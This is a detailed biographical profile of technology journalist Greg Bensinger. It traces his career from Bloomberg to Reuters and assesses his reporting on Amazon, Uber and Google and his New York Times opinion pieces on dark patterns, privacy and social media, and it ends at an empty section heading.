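# Greg Bensinger: technology journalist at the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, the New York Times and Reuters

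## His posts, dates and beats from Bloomberg to Reuters

Greg Bensinger is an American technology journalist based in San Francisco. Since December 2022 he has worked for Reuters, writing mostly about Amazon, artificial intelligence and driverless cars. Before that he covered Amazon and Uber for the Wall Street Journal, and Google and AI for the Washington Post, and sat on the editorial board of the New York Times, the group of opinion journalists who set that paper's institutional positions. He comes from Seattle, studied English at the University of Virginia and has a master's in journalism from Columbia.

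Most of the dates below come from hiring announcements, the short memos that editors usually send to staff when a reporter joins. Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, has published several about Bensinger. The memos are good evidence of when he started a job and what his new editors wanted from him, but they are less reliable about his earlier jobs, which they summarize in a line or two.

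| Employer | Dates | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bloomberg News | About January 2005 to mid-2011 | Carmakers, then newspapers, then telecoms |
| Dow Jones Newswires and the Wall Street Journal | Mid-2011 to March 2019 | Telecoms and technology; Amazon and e-commerce; Uber, Lyft, Airbnb, venture capital |
| Washington Post | 25 March 2019 to early 2020 | AI, algorithms, Google |
| New York Times Opinion | Early March 2020 to an unknown date in 2022 | Technology editorials and signed pieces; newsletter editing by January 2022 |
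| Reuters | From 5 December 2022 | Technology |

### Bloomberg, 2005 to 2011

Bensinger probably joined Bloomberg News in about January 2005, though none of the announcements gives the date. The earliest, *Dow Jones hires Bensinger to replace Cheng* (Roush, 2011), listed how long he had spent on each beat, meaning the company or subject that a reporter covers continuously. He had spent three years and ten months on the auto industry, 18 months on newspapers and 14 months on telecoms, a total of six and a half years before the notice appeared on 18 July 2011. The estimate assumes that the beats followed one another without a gap and that all three were at Bloomberg, which Roush did not specify. Editors at the Post and the Times later put his time at Bloomberg at six years, close to this estimate.

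By the same arithmetic, he stopped covering cars in about November 2008 and newspapers in about May 2010. Those dates roughly fit the stories later credited to him. The Post's editors said he covered the "precipitous slides into bankruptcy" of Chrysler and General Motors. Chrysler filed in April 2009 and General Motors in June, so if the months are right, he covered the slide but had changed beats before the filings. The newspaper dates fit better. Roush mentioned his coverage of McGraw-Hill's sale of BusinessWeek to Bloomberg itself in late 2009, and his stories on the growing circulation and new regional issues of the Wall Street Journal, where he later worked.

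On the telecoms beat he covered the big wireless carriers, their labor disputes and the arrival of 4G networks. He had not yet specialized in Silicon Valley technology companies. By mid-2011 he had spent more than half of his time at Bloomberg covering cars, and twelve years later he wrote about driverless cars for Reuters.

All of this was news reporting, as was everything he published until March 2020. A beat reporter finds out what a company or an agency has done and attributes every contested statement to its source. The reporter can reach critical findings, and Bensinger sometimes has. But convention forbids advocacy, so a news story showing that a company's practice harms people would not go on to tell Congress to ban it. Nearly two decades of bylines are therefore weak evidence of what Bensinger himself thinks. A run of stories about one company's failings might reflect his own concerns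 or the beat his editors gave him.

### Dow Jones and the Wall Street Journal, 2011 to 2019

Dow Jones Newswires hired Bensinger to cover telecoms and technology, replacing Roger Cheng, who had left a month earlier for the technology site CNET. Newswires is a wire service that supplies reports to other outlets and to financial clients, who may trade on them within seconds. Its parent, Dow Jones & Company, also publishes the Wall Street Journal.

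Later employers dropped the distinction between Dow Jones Newswires and the Journal. *Washington Post hires WSJ reporter Bensinger* (Roush, 2019) reproduces a Post memo that gives his time at the Journal as "nearly the past eight years", which the Times rounded up to eight. July 2011 to March 2019 is about seven years and eight months, so the figure works only if it includes his time at Newswires. This is a mild simplification, since the two had the same owner, but it obscures any telecoms reporting he did for Dow Jones. The job he took in 2011 included telecoms, yet all the later summaries assign that beat to his time at Bloomberg and begin his Journal years with e-commerce.

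It is unknown when Bensinger moved to the Amazon beat. The Post's editors wrote, without giving dates, that at the Journal he first covered e-commerce, including Amazon's growth in retail, advertising and publishing, and then Silicon Valley's workplace culture, its venture capital firms, and Uber, Lyft and Airbnb. Another Post memo, published by Talking Biz News, was about the hiring of Laura Stevens, whose last beat at the Journal was Amazon. Stevens broke the news in November 2018 that Amazon would split its second headquarters between New York and Crystal City, Virginia, so Bensinger had presumably left the beat by then. He also moved from New York to San Francisco at some point in these years, since the Times later said he had worked for the Journal in both cities.

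On 8 April 2019, two weeks after Bensinger was due to start at the Post, the Journal's business editor, Jamie Heller, reassigned Uber, Lyft and Airbnb to the reporter Eliot Brown in a memo that Roush (2019) published. The Post's editors had named the same three companies as Bensinger's. The memo also made Dana Mattioli the Journal's new Amazon reporter, so by 2019 the paper was treating Amazon and the ride-hailing companies as separate beats.

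### The Washington Post, 2019 to 2020

The Post announced on 28 February 2019 that it had hired him as its "artificial intelligence and algorithms reporter", starting on 25 March. The editors said he would look at how Google and other powerful companies used these technologies to shape "what we buy, where we live and with whom we work".

That was early for a job with AI in its name at a general newspaper, more than three years before ChatGPT. The term meant something different then. The Post had in mind software that ranks search results, recommends products and matches workers with shifts, and the editors were interested in its influence on ordinary people's choices. The assignment, as they described it, did not include the question of whether machines might become dangerously capable.

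Later accounts describe his job at the Post more narrowly. The Times wrote in February 2020 that he had covered "Google, artificial intelligence and algorithms". By December 2022 Reuters was calling him the Post's "Google beat reporter", which left out AI. Google was part of his original assignment, so Reuters was not exactly wrong. But the Times memo is the better guide, because Times editors wrote it while he was still at the Post and listed some of his work there. Of the three stories they picked out, one was about Uber's internal investigators, one about Amazon's warehouses and only one about Google, which looks more like the broad assignment of 2019 than a single-company beat.

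### New York Times Opinion, 2020 to 2022

He stayed at the Post for a little under a year. James Bennet, then the editorial page editor of the New York Times, hired him as a technology writer and a member of the editorial board, starting in early March 2020. Roush (2020) published Bennet's announcement on 11 February 2020 in *Washington Post tech reporter Bensinger to join NY Times opinion page*.

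This was a bigger change than his earlier moves because it took him out of news altogether. News and opinion have separate chains of command at the Times. When Bennet was appointed, Poynter (2016) reported that he would answer to the publisher and that Dean Baquet, the executive editor who ran the newsroom, had no authority over the editorial and op-ed pages. When A. G. Sulzberger took over responsibility for the opinion pages from his father, Poynter (2017) explained that the arrangement is meant to reinforce the divide between news and opinion. Outsiders do not always respect that divide. Columbia Journalism Review described how an Opinion video angered officials in Afghanistan, some of whom threatened to close the paper's Kabul bureau, although the bureau had no part in making the video. Opinion editors tried to explain the difference, with little success.

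A member of the Times editorial board can write signed opinion pieces, which make the writer's own argument, or unsigned editorials, which give the newspaper's position as agreed by the board. One member may draft an editorial and another may disagree with it, and readers can't tell which. An unsigned Times editorial on technology from 2020 or 2021 might therefore be largely Bensinger's work and still be poor evidence of his personal opinion. The better evidence is in his signed pieces, and his job allowed him to argue in print under his own name only from March 2020 until some point in 2022.

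Bennet supervised little of it because he resigned in June 2020, about three months after Bensinger arrived. Nieman Lab recounted that he left after his section published an op-ed calling for federal troops to suppress protests. Kathleen Kingsbury replaced him as acting editor, and the Times confirmed her in the post the following January.

By early 2022 Bensinger's job had changed again. Ahmed (2022), in *New York Times adds to Opinion team*, published part of a staff memo on 28 January announcing that he had joined the newsletter editing team. He was to remain on the board and write about technology "from time to time". He stayed in the opinion department, since Kingsbury runs both the newsletters and the editorial board, according to ISOJ's conference profile *Kathleen Kingsbury*. According to the fuller text of the memo in Editor & Publisher, the board had substantially cut the number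 of editorials it ran over the previous six months, to save the paper's institutional voice for the most important issues. That left less writing for its members, which may help to explain the move, but the memo does not connect the two, and he may simply have wanted to edit.

The January memo is also the last dated record of him at the Times. He left in the roughly ten months between then and his first day at Reuters, but the exact date is unknown. Reuters introduced him as a former member of the editorial board and did not mention the newsletters.

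### Reuters, from December 2022

Kenneth Li, the global technology editor at Reuters, announced on 5 December 2022 that Bensinger was starting that day as a technology correspondent in San Francisco. In the memo, which appears in *Reuters hires Bensinger as a tech correspondent* (Roush, 2022), Li wrote that Bensinger would cover "the biggest tech stories of the day" and did not assign him a particular company. Li did not mention AI; OpenAI had released ChatGPT only five days earlier.

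The move put him back in news, and wire reporting is stricter than newspaper reporting about keeping opinion out. A wire correspondent writes for editors at hundreds of other outlets, with different politics and in different countries, and for investors who want the facts quickly. Copy that argued a case would be hard to sell to all of them. The Reuters Trust Principles of 1941 also commit the agency to "freedom from bias". Bensinger can still write explainers, which give the background to a dispute and the arguments of the people he quotes, as he did in August 2024 with a California bill to regulate AI.

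Readers often find Bensinger's Reuters stories in client outlets, which can write their own headlines. In November 2023, the Australian technology site iTnews ran one of his reports under the headline "Amazon.com previews FTC defence". The Australian spelling suggests that a local editor wrote or changed it, so the tone of such a headline isn't reliable evidence of Bensinger's own.

Although his announced job was technology in general, he seems to have gone back to covering Amazon, as he did at the Journal. Of nine stories that iTnews lists under his name between February 2023 and January 2026, seven concern Amazon or people who sell through it. The other two are about a Google office and Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI. Insurance Journal, an American trade publication, lists five more, of which two are about Amazon, two are about General Motors' driverless-car unit, Cruise, and one is the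 California explainer. That makes nine Amazon stories out of fourteen, though neither list is a fair sample, since an IT site and an insurance magazine each pick stories that suit their readers.

The most recent item on the Insurance Journal list, dated 2 June 2026, reports that a Virginia resident had sued Amazon over a facial recognition feature from Ring, its home security camera business. This is the best evidence that Bensinger is still at Reuters, since none of the announcements mentions a later move.

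## Reporting on Amazon, Uber and Google, 2011 to 2020

James Bennet announced that the New York Times had hired Bensinger in a 2020 memo, which Roush published. The only Journal reporting Bennet praised in any detail was about Amazon's plans to deliver its own packages. He counted Bensinger "among the first journalists" to show how far those plans went. Hiring memos tend to be generous, but readers can check this claim because Amazon has since built the delivery network.

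### Amazon's delivery network

In January 2014 Bensinger wrote in the Journal about a patent Amazon had gained the month before on "anticipatory shipping", which means sending out goods before anyone orders them. The Swedish blog post *Amazon vill skicka ditt paket innan du beställer det* quoted his explanation that Amazon would use past orders and other data to predict what people in an area would want, then keep the boxes at hubs or on trucks until someone ordered them. If a prediction was wrong, according to RetailWire's *Amazon gets mind reading/shipping patent*, Amazon could offer the customer a discount or give the item away, which might cost less than taking it back.

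A patent is weak evidence of what a company will do, and the Swedish blogger remarked that it was hard to tell which of Amazon's patents were for show. Bensinger wrote only that Amazon "may" ship packages before customers buy them. PBS NewsHour was less careful and called this a plan in *Amazon plans to ship packages before you buy them* (2014).

Three months later, he and a Journal colleague, Laura Stevens, reported that Amazon was using contract drivers to make its own deliveries from a parking lot at Candlestick Park in San Francisco, and was doing much the same in Los Angeles and New York. *Amazon.com developing its own ‘last-mile’ network, WSJ reports*, an article in the trucking trade publication CCJ, linked the tests to late packages the previous Christmas and to shipping costs that had risen 31% in the latest quarter. It also cited a job advertisement in which Amazon said it could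 not keep relying solely on traditional carriers, so the plan was not entirely secret. UPS declined to comment for the Journal's story. FedEx's chief executive, Fred Smith, had said in December that Amazon could certainly make local deliveries, but that the big carriers would still move the vast majority of packages.

In June 2015 Bensinger reported that Amazon was developing an app that would pay ordinary people to drop off packages on their way somewhere else. City shops would store the packages for a fee. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon May Be Counting on You to Deliver Its Packages* (2015) reproduced the start of his article. His sources were unnamed "people familiar with the matter", who warned that Amazon might drop the idea, and Amazon declined to comment. Business Insider's *Amazon might start paying normal people to deliver its packages* (2015) credited him with the scoop but misspelled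 his name. Amazon again wanted to cut costs. It had spent $8.7 billion on shipping the year before, or 9.8% of its sales, according to figures that Reilly (2015), in *Amazon ponders crowdsourcing deliveries with ‘On My Way’ program*, took from the Journal. Reilly wondered who would pay for a lost package and how Amazon would vet the couriers.

Just over three months later, Amazon launched Flex and advertised for drivers at $18 to $25 an hour, as Rao (2015) reported in *Amazon unveils new on-demand delivery service, Flex*. Bensinger's sources had correctly said that Amazon would hire members of the public and that drivers would use an app. They were less accurate about how the work would be arranged, since Flex drivers collected packages from Amazon's warehouses and worked in shifts.

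*Amazon's Newest Ambition* (Bensinger and Stevens, 2016), published in September, gave the fullest account of Amazon's delivery plans. Nearly two dozen current and former Amazon managers and business partners told the reporters that the company eventually wanted to carry packages for other retailers and for consumers too. Some executives called the plan "Consume the City", according to Business Insider's *Amazon has a secret plan to replace FedEx and UPS*. In public, Amazon executives were saying that the company's own deliveries just added capacity, especially at Christmas.

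Unnamed managers can exaggerate or know only part of a plan, so the article's other evidence matters. MWPVL International, a supply-chain consultancy, counted roughly 70 sites in 21 states, most less than two years old, from which Amazon delivered its own packages. Amazon was also leasing 40 Boeing 767s. Citigroup analysts put the average cost of a UPS or FedEx delivery at $7.81 and estimated that Amazon could save $1.1 billion a year by leaving both carriers. The strongest sign that Amazon wanted more than extra help at Christmas was a small test in Los Angeles, where it gave some customers boxes to send parcels of their own. However, the article also said that the test kept trucks from returning empty.

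FedEx and UPS did not believe it. FedEx's finance chief, Alan Graf, called the investment needed to copy their networks "daunting" and "unrealistic". He had some grounds for this, since the two carriers together had about 4,000 facilities and more than 1,000 planes, and DHL had already spent billions in a failed attempt to enter the American market.

Graf was wrong about volume. Amazon delivered 6.7 billion packages in the United States in 2025, more than the Postal Service (6.6 billion), UPS (4.4 billion) or FedEx (3.6 billion), according to estimates from the consultancy ShipMatrix reported by Supply Chain Dive (2026). UPS and FedEx still led in revenue, partly because they had been giving up cheap home deliveries. Amazon took longer to become a carrier for everyone else. It listed transportation and logistics services among its competitors in a regulatory filing in early 2019, according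 to Newcomb (2019) in *Amazon Delivers Its Shipping Intentions to FedEx, UPS, USPS via Regulatory Filing*. It already carried some parcels for sales made elsewhere before it opened its distribution, shipping and fulfillment services to outside businesses generally in May 2026, according to Axios' *Amazon takes aim at the supply chain* (2026). Amazon has projected internally that it will deliver more than 86% of its own packages in 2027, but it told Business Insider that such forecasts are preliminary, according to Garland (2026) in *Amazon projects reduced reliance on USPS, UPS for delivery*.

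The 2016 story was right about the plan, nearly ten years before Amazon finished carrying it out. It also seems fair to call the story "among the first", but not "first", because the trade publication SCDigest noted in its summary of the Journal's story that it had already written about Amazon's ambition to run an end-to-end logistics network.

### From Uber and Airbnb to the algorithms beat

In the memo that Roush published, the Post's editors described the rest of his Journal work only in outline and named no individual stories. They wrote that Uber, Lyft and Airbnb were "making themselves vital parts of the new economy", but that admiring phrase is the editors' own and doesn't show whether his coverage of those companies was friendly.

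His coverage of those companies helps explain why the Post gave him a beat on AI and algorithms. Uber's main product is software that matches drivers with passengers, and Airbnb's matches travelers with homes. The Post defined the beat by how such software influenced people's shopping, housing and work, with little regard for the technology itself. Even a very simple program, like the one in his best-documented Post story, could belong on the beat if it changed how someone shopped or worked.

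### Games in Amazon's warehouses

The Post published that story on 21 May 2019. Gizmodo embedded a tweet from the same day in which Bensinger described the story as his reporting, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV carried it in full. Amazon had begun offering video games to workers at one warehouse in late 2017 and had since expanded them to five warehouses, including ones in suburban Seattle and near Manchester, England.

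Workers played the games while doing their ordinary job. A "picker" stood at a workstation while a wheeled robot brought over a tall set of shelves. Lights or a screen showed which item to take, the picker put it in a bin, and scanning devices recorded that the task was done. The game software turned that record into movement on a small screen. In MissionRacer, each picker drove a car around a track and could speed it up only by picking goods faster. In other games, workers raced dragons or built a castle together. Amazon could have individuals, teams or entire floors compete. Workers said the graphics looked like early Nintendo games.

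Players won points and virtual badges. An employee said workers in at least one warehouse used their high scores to press managers for extra Swag Bucks, an internal currency that buys Amazon-branded stickers and clothes. These prizes were worth less than those at Uber and Lyft, which the article said were offering drivers cash for hitting targets such as 60 rides in a week.

Much of this came from workers who feared reprisals and spoke anonymously. Amazon would not provide images of the games and banned workers from bringing in cameras, but Fast Company partly confirmed the accounts, having seen the dragon game firsthand and published a screenshot.

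Workers were fairly positive about the games, saying that they relieved the tedium. One said she had at times picked nearly 500 items in an hour while racing a virtual car. Employees at several sites said the required rate had risen from 100 items an hour to 300 and later to nearly 400 as warehouse work changed. These figures don't show how much the games affected output, because they compare one worker's best hours with a general requirement. The article gave no figures for the same people with and without the games. Amazon declined to discuss its targets.

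Gabe Zichermann, a consultant who has written three books on gamification (the use of scores, contests and rewards to change how people work), thought that even a small reduction in drudgery would make workers happier. He also described how an employer could abuse gamification. A gold star that takes 20 solved customer complaints today might take 22 or 25 later, and the worker might never notice because companies usually keep the games' algorithms secret. Jane McGonigal, a game designer, said that competition is fun only for a short time, and that people who fall behind their colleagues may stop enjoying it, which can make the games counterproductive.

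Amazon replied that playing was optional and that it neither monitored the game results nor penalized workers who didn't play. But it did monitor how fast people worked, including the picking that the games scored, and it could fire or reassign slow workers. Bensinger pointed out that if the games made players faster, workers who refused to play could start to look slow. Amazon's promise to ignore the game scores did little to protect them from this.

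One sentence in the article went beyond attributed fact, saying that Amazon was "slyly pushing workers" to compete. The article gave no source for "slyly", which is as close to an opinion as anything in the story, though an editor could have added the word. Like other Post stories about Amazon, the article disclosed that Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, owned the newspaper.

Amazon kept the games. Input, citing The Information, later reported that the company was expanding them to warehouses in at least 20 states.

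### People who avoid Google

The Times memo also mentioned a July 2019 profile of people who try to do without Google, and repeated the article's phrase for them, "a hearty few holdouts." The article, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *Never-Googlers*, opens with Gregory Kelly of Newberry, South Carolina, who drove about 40 miles to buy his favorite muesli because he believed the maker's website was full of Google tracking software.

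Bensinger interviewed six people who were cutting Google out of their lives or trying to. Most objected to how much data the company collects and combines. Janet Vertesi, a Princeton sociologist who had avoided Google since 2012, complained that information from Gmail fed into its mapping software whether or not a person used Google Maps. Amy Manlapas, a teacher in Atlanta, objected because she thought YouTube, which Google owns, had been too soft on a commentator who mocked a gay reporter.

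None of the people trying to quit Google found it easy. Joshua Greenbaum, a consultant in Berkeley, paid about $100 a year for Microsoft's office software but kept a Gmail account for spam and still watched YouTube. He said the improvement was mostly in "self-righteousness". Jonathan Mayer, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubted that anyone could quit completely, because other companies' websites and apps run on Google's data centers. Someone using Target or Snapchat, for example, may still be using Google.

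Google's spokesman said the company wanted to help people control their data "even if they want to leave", and pointed to its tool for downloading it. Google gave no figures on how many people had left, so the article could not show how common leaving was. It cited indirect evidence, such as the rise in daily searches on DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine, from 23.5 million to 42.4 million in a year. But people can use DuckDuckGo without giving up Google.

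The article's weakest argument is that Google and Facebook could "easily absorb" the loss of revenue if they tracked people less. It relied on a study of a large media company, which found that targeting advertisements by people's online behavior brought in only 4% more revenue. Google also runs the system that places advertisements, while the media company only sells space for them, so the finding might be poor evidence about Google even if it is correct for the media company.

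### Uber's investigators

Of these stories, the Uber one affected politicians most, though it had the least to do with algorithms. *When rides go wrong* (Bensinger, 2019), published on 25 September 2019, described a team of nearly 80 people in a Phoenix office tower who handled the worst incidents on Uber rides, including sexual assaults. They used phone headsets and GPS data from the rides, and Uber coached them to put the company's interests first.

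His sources included a former investigator, Lilli Flores, who spoke under her own name. Business Insider's *Uber's investigations unit reportedly protects the company before riders* summarized her account, in which investigators could not report a driver to the police or advise a passenger to go to the police or find a lawyer. Uber also did not let them warn other ride-hailing companies, so a driver it had banned for misconduct could sign up with Lyft.

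Uber disputed the charge that it put itself ahead of passengers, according to a CBS News report in KYMA's *Uber unveils new safety features*. Tracey Breeden, Uber's head of women's safety, told the Post that the company was "not judge and jury to determine whether a crime has occurred". She had a point, since an accusation is not proof, but that doesn't explain why an investigator should be forbidden to suggest that a passenger call the police herself.

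The next day Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to the heads of Uber and Lyft. The Post's report, *Sen. Blumenthal criticizes Uber, Lyft driver review processes*, quoted his letter to Uber, in which he cited Breeden's remark as a sign of a "brazenly careless attitude". In California, Assemblywoman Lorena Gonzalez said she was drafting a bill and considering a requirement to report assault allegations.

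Uber announced new safety features the same day, and The Logic, a Canadian business publication, noted the timing. The article does not deserve credit for them. Uber was to begin releasing the features within weeks, so it had probably been working on them for some time. CBS also said one aim was to stop passengers from getting into the wrong car, which is unrelated to how Uber investigates its drivers.

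Uber later published its own count of about 3,000 sexual assault reports for 2018. In a Post interview that NDTV republished, its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, compared the number with Uber's billions of rides and said 99.9% of them had passed without any incident. In 2025, the New York Times obtained information from sealed court records showing that Uber had received 400,181 reports of sexual assault or misconduct between 2017 and 2022, or about one every eight minutes, as Representative Dingell (2026) recounted in a letter to the company. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the second includes misconduct short of assault.

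## Opinion writing at the New York Times, 2020 to 2022

Between October 2020 and October 2021, Bensinger signed at least five opinion pieces at the Times, on social media, manipulative design, online advertising, Apple and the ride-hailing companies. In these he could say what he thought should change, whereas in his Post reporting on Uber's investigators he had left that to a senator and a state assemblywoman. His clearest call for regulation came in "Stopping the Manipulation Machines" (2021), about dark patterns, which are interfaces designed to steer people into choices they might not otherwise make.

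### The argument against dark patterns

Bensinger's first example was Amazon, which let customers buy with a single click but made cancelling a $119 Prime subscription "a labyrinthine process" of many screens. The blogger Nick Heer quoted this description in *A New York Times Editorial Board Member Calls for Regulation*, on Pixel Envy. Ticketmaster's customers had to get past offers of insurance and razor subscriptions, and then received text messages with no clear way to stop them. He also listed hidden unsubscribe links, countdown timers, boxes already ticked for marketing emails, and red X's that open a new page.

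He argued from these examples that companies use dark patterns because they work, so nobody should expect companies to stop voluntarily. He conceded that no law could anticipate every trick, but said lawmakers could start by "cracking down on these clearly deceptive practices".

Others were already making this case. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer had introduced a bill against dark patterns in the previous Congress, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, held a workshop on them in April 2021. In *Taking Action on Dark Patterns*, Hendrix and Sinders (2021) argued just before the workshop that regulators already knew enough to act.

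It is hard to decide which designs are clearly deceptive. Bensinger's own list included giant blinking sign-up buttons, which are annoying but don't mislead anyone. The working group that Hendrix and Sinders convened also struggled with the definition, and asked, "What is simply sales?" Stanford HAI's *Can’t Unsubscribe?* suggested starting with the blatant cases, which would include Bensinger's complaint about Prime. Lawmakers could require companies to make cancelling as easy to find and start as signing up, and leave the subtler designs until experts had worked through examples.

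The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected to the whole category of dark patterns in *The FTC’s Efforts to Label Practices Dark Patterns* (2023). It agreed that the FTC should pursue companies that unlawfully deceive people, but complained that the agency was using a "pejorative term" to portray the tech industry as manipulative and to involve regulators in product design. This worry is reasonable when applied to blinking buttons, but it has much less force against Bensinger's narrower demand, which was about deception.

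### The Times's own subscriptions

Heer asked the more awkward question of how to cancel a subscription to the New York Times. The paper told subscribers to phone or chat online with a "Customer Care Advocate", so they couldn't cancel without an employee's help. Heer wrote that Bensinger never mentioned this policy, even though he linked to an online "Hall of Shame" of dark patterns that included the Times.

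Nir Eyal, who has written two books about how technology products hold people's attention, described cancelling his New York Times subscription in Nir and Far's *Cancel the New York Times?*. He clicked through three screens to reach the choice between phone and chat. The phone line had closed for the day, so he used the chat, where an agent made him several rounds of offers before cancelling the subscription. He wrote that signing up takes seconds but cancelling took several minutes. Designers call a service that is easy to join and hard to leave a "roach motel", after the insect trap.

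Eyal blamed the culture of large companies rather than Bensinger, whose criticism of dark patterns he called "laudable". He thought that probably fewer than ten people at the Times ran the cancellation process, and that one of them had most likely used the numbers to pick the design that kept the most subscribers, perhaps without realizing that it was a dark pattern.

The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't weaken the case for regulation. How the Times treats its subscribers has no bearing on whether Amazon should have to let people cancel easily. If anything, the paper's conduct supports Bensinger's argument. By Eyal's account, the Times used the design because it made money, and kept it after a member of its editorial board had condemned the practice. A general law would also have applied to the Times, so Bensinger was arguing against his employer's financial interest.

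The charge does count against the piece as journalism. The Post disclosed in its Amazon stories that Jeff Bezos owned the paper, and Bensinger could have added a similar sentence about Times subscriptions. Eyal guessed that Bensinger didn't know because he had never tried to cancel one. That may be true, but Bensinger could have found out from the list he linked to.

Eyal disagreed with Bensinger mainly about the remedy. He warned that waiting for regulators risked "ham-fisted legislation that limits innovation", and proposed that companies instead apply a "regret test", in which designers ask whether people would still do what the design encourages if they knew everything the designer knows. Eyal suspected that many people would not subscribe to the Times if they knew what cancelling involved.

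It is a good question, but companies have little reason to ask it when the answer would cost them money. Nir and Far argued that dark patterns are still bad for business in the end, because customers who feel trapped complain to others and don't come back. But if that were obvious to companies, they would presumably have dropped the practice already. The test is also harder to run than Eyal suggested. He cited advice that a usability test needs as few as five people, which may be enough to find a confusing button but is far too few to estimate whether a tenth or half of all customers would regret subscribing. He wanted companies to base their limits on that share.

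### The FTC's case over Prime

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that the company had used dark patterns to enroll millions of people in Prime without their consent and had knowingly made it hard for them to leave. Amazon called the claims "false on the facts and the law", according to a Reuters report that FBC News republished as *Amazon duped millions of consumers into enrolling in Prime* (2023).

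The FTC's investigation began in 2021, the year of Bensinger's piece, according to IBTimes UK's *FTC Amazon Prime Lawsuit Settlement*. There is no evidence that he prompted it, and one of the agency's commissioners had already issued a statement on dark patterns in September 2020. But the FTC described cancelling Prime much as he had, saying that customers had to go through several screens, turn down special offers and confirm their decision repeatedly. Amazon reportedly called the process "Iliad" internally, after Homer's long poem.

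On 17 September 2025 the court ruled partly for the FTC before trial, according to OpenClassActions' *Amazon Prime FTC Settlement*, a page for people seeking refunds. It found that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act by taking customers' billing details before telling them the material terms. The trial opened the following Tuesday. Amazon settled that Thursday without admitting guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

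Amazon agreed to pay $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion civil penalty, which the FTC called its largest ever for a rule violation. The agency also released excerpts from internal documents in which Amazon staff called selling subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted ones "an unspoken cancer". Amazon must now let customers cancel Prime by the same method they used to join, according to TheWrap's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Allegations*. It must also offer a clear button for declining Prime, and can no longer label the button "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

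Greene (2026) reported in *How to File a Claim in the $2.5 Billion Amazon Prime Settlement* that Amazon maintained it had "always followed the law". The settlement covered an estimated 35 million people, so the refund money came to about $43 each, well under half the price of a year's membership when Bensinger wrote. By September 2026, Amazon had paid out more than $845 million, according to the FTC, and a revised order had raised the maximum payment per customer from $51 to $200.

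Bensinger chose his main example well, and the settlement fixed the problem he had complained about. But it is weaker support for his claim that lawmakers needed to act. The FTC relied on laws Congress had already passed, which suggests that existing rules against deception were enough for a case this blatant. Enforcement was slow, though. Refunds are available to people who signed up or tried to cancel as late as June 2025, four years after his piece, and a more specific law might have worked faster. Because the case settled, the court never decided at trial whether the cancellation process was illegal, and its earlier ruling against Amazon was about billing details.

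### Tracking and Apple

In May 2021 Bensinger wrote about Apple's new requirement that every iPhone app ask permission before tracking its user across the internet. Users could already refuse, but few knew how because companies had made the option hard to find. Once asked, only 6% of daily American users agreed to be tracked, according to the analytics firm Flurry. Bensinger concluded that technology companies' longstanding claim that people cared more about free services than about privacy "was nonsense". The Star Tribune reprinted the piece as *Americans actually want online privacy. Shocking* (2021).

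Bensinger made too much of this striking figure. He ended by writing that 94% of Americans "liked it that way", but Flurry had counted only people using Apple's latest software. Those people also gave up nothing by refusing to be tracked. Some might still prefer tracking to paying for Facebook, but Apple didn't ask about that.

Facebook objected that small businesses needed targeted advertising to find customers. Bensinger answered that the company was protecting its own advertising sales, which had reached $25.4 billion in the first quarter of 2021. He cited the study he had used at the Post, in which behavioral targeting raised a website's revenue by only 4%. The study suited this argument better than his earlier one, because he was now writing about websites and apps that sell advertising space, as the company in the study did. But it doesn't address Facebook's point about small businesses,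 which buy that space. He suggested that small businesses use contextual advertising, which relies on broader clues such as age and location, but he gave no figures on how well it works.

He added that advertisers might spend what they saved on "traditional media", without mentioning that the Times sells advertising too.

His conclusion was also milder than in the piece on dark patterns. He noted that Americans had no federal right to privacy, but he didn't ask Congress for one. He called Apple's change "a step forward", told Google to get serious about consumers' rights and told advertisers to listen. This is hard to reconcile with his view that companies won't reform themselves, though he partly explained the exception by noting that Apple earns little from advertising, so it could afford to protect privacy while hurting its competitors.

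Bensinger (2021) was harder on Apple that August in *Apple's Illusion of Privacy Is Getting Harder to Sell*, written during the dispute over Apple's plan to scan for images of child sexual abuse. The Macalope (2021), a pseudonymous Apple columnist, gave the fullest reply in *How I learned to stop worrying and trust Apple's privacy policy* and found two faults. First, Bensinger had suggested that Android phones may be less vulnerable than iPhones to broad attacks like those using the Pegasus spyware. The researchers who uncovered those attacks had warned against that comparison, since they found more infected iPhones partly because iPhones keep better records. Second, Bensinger had described Apple's access to text messages in iCloud backups as a "workaround", when Apple had never encrypted the backups in the same way as messages in transit.

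These are real errors, and the first could mislead someone choosing a phone. But The Macalope accepted much of the criticism of Apple and agreed with Bensinger's conclusions, including that Apple's Safari browser should offer Global Privacy Control, a setting that tells websites not to sell a user's data. The columnist also thought it was a mistake to rely on for-profit companies to protect civil rights. Bensinger had made a similar argument about dark patterns.

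### Social media before the 2020 election

In the earliest of the five pieces, published on 6 October 2020, Bensinger called social media "a cesspool" and urged Americans to stay off it at least until they had voted. He wrote that false claims about coronavirus cures, postal voting and Kamala Harris's eligibility to be vice president were spreading widely, and that the platforms were not taking the problem seriously enough.

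Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, replied in Stratechery's *Twitter, Responsibility, and Accountability* that the Times preferred to blame Facebook for the 2016 election and overlook its own part. He cited a Columbia Journalism Review count of the paper's front pages. In six days just before the election, the Times ran ten front-page stories about Hillary Clinton's emails, as many as it ran on all policy issues in the 69 days before the vote.

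This criticism of the Times matters more than the one about subscriptions, because it concerns whether Bensinger's advice would work. Thompson also quoted research on claims of voting fraud in 2020, which found that political elites and the mass media led the effort to spread them, with social media secondary. If so, a voter who gave up Facebook but kept watching television news would still have heard many of the same claims. The advice could still have helped people who got most of their news from their social media feeds.

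Thompson also worried about pressing platforms to do more. About a week after Bensinger's piece, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Joe Biden's son Hunter. Thompson thought the story was probably fabricated, but he called the ban outrageous and said it had only spread the story further. Bensinger hadn't asked for anything like that, but in the passage Thompson quoted, he said little about what taking misinformation seriously would involve.

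### Uber and Lyft's promises

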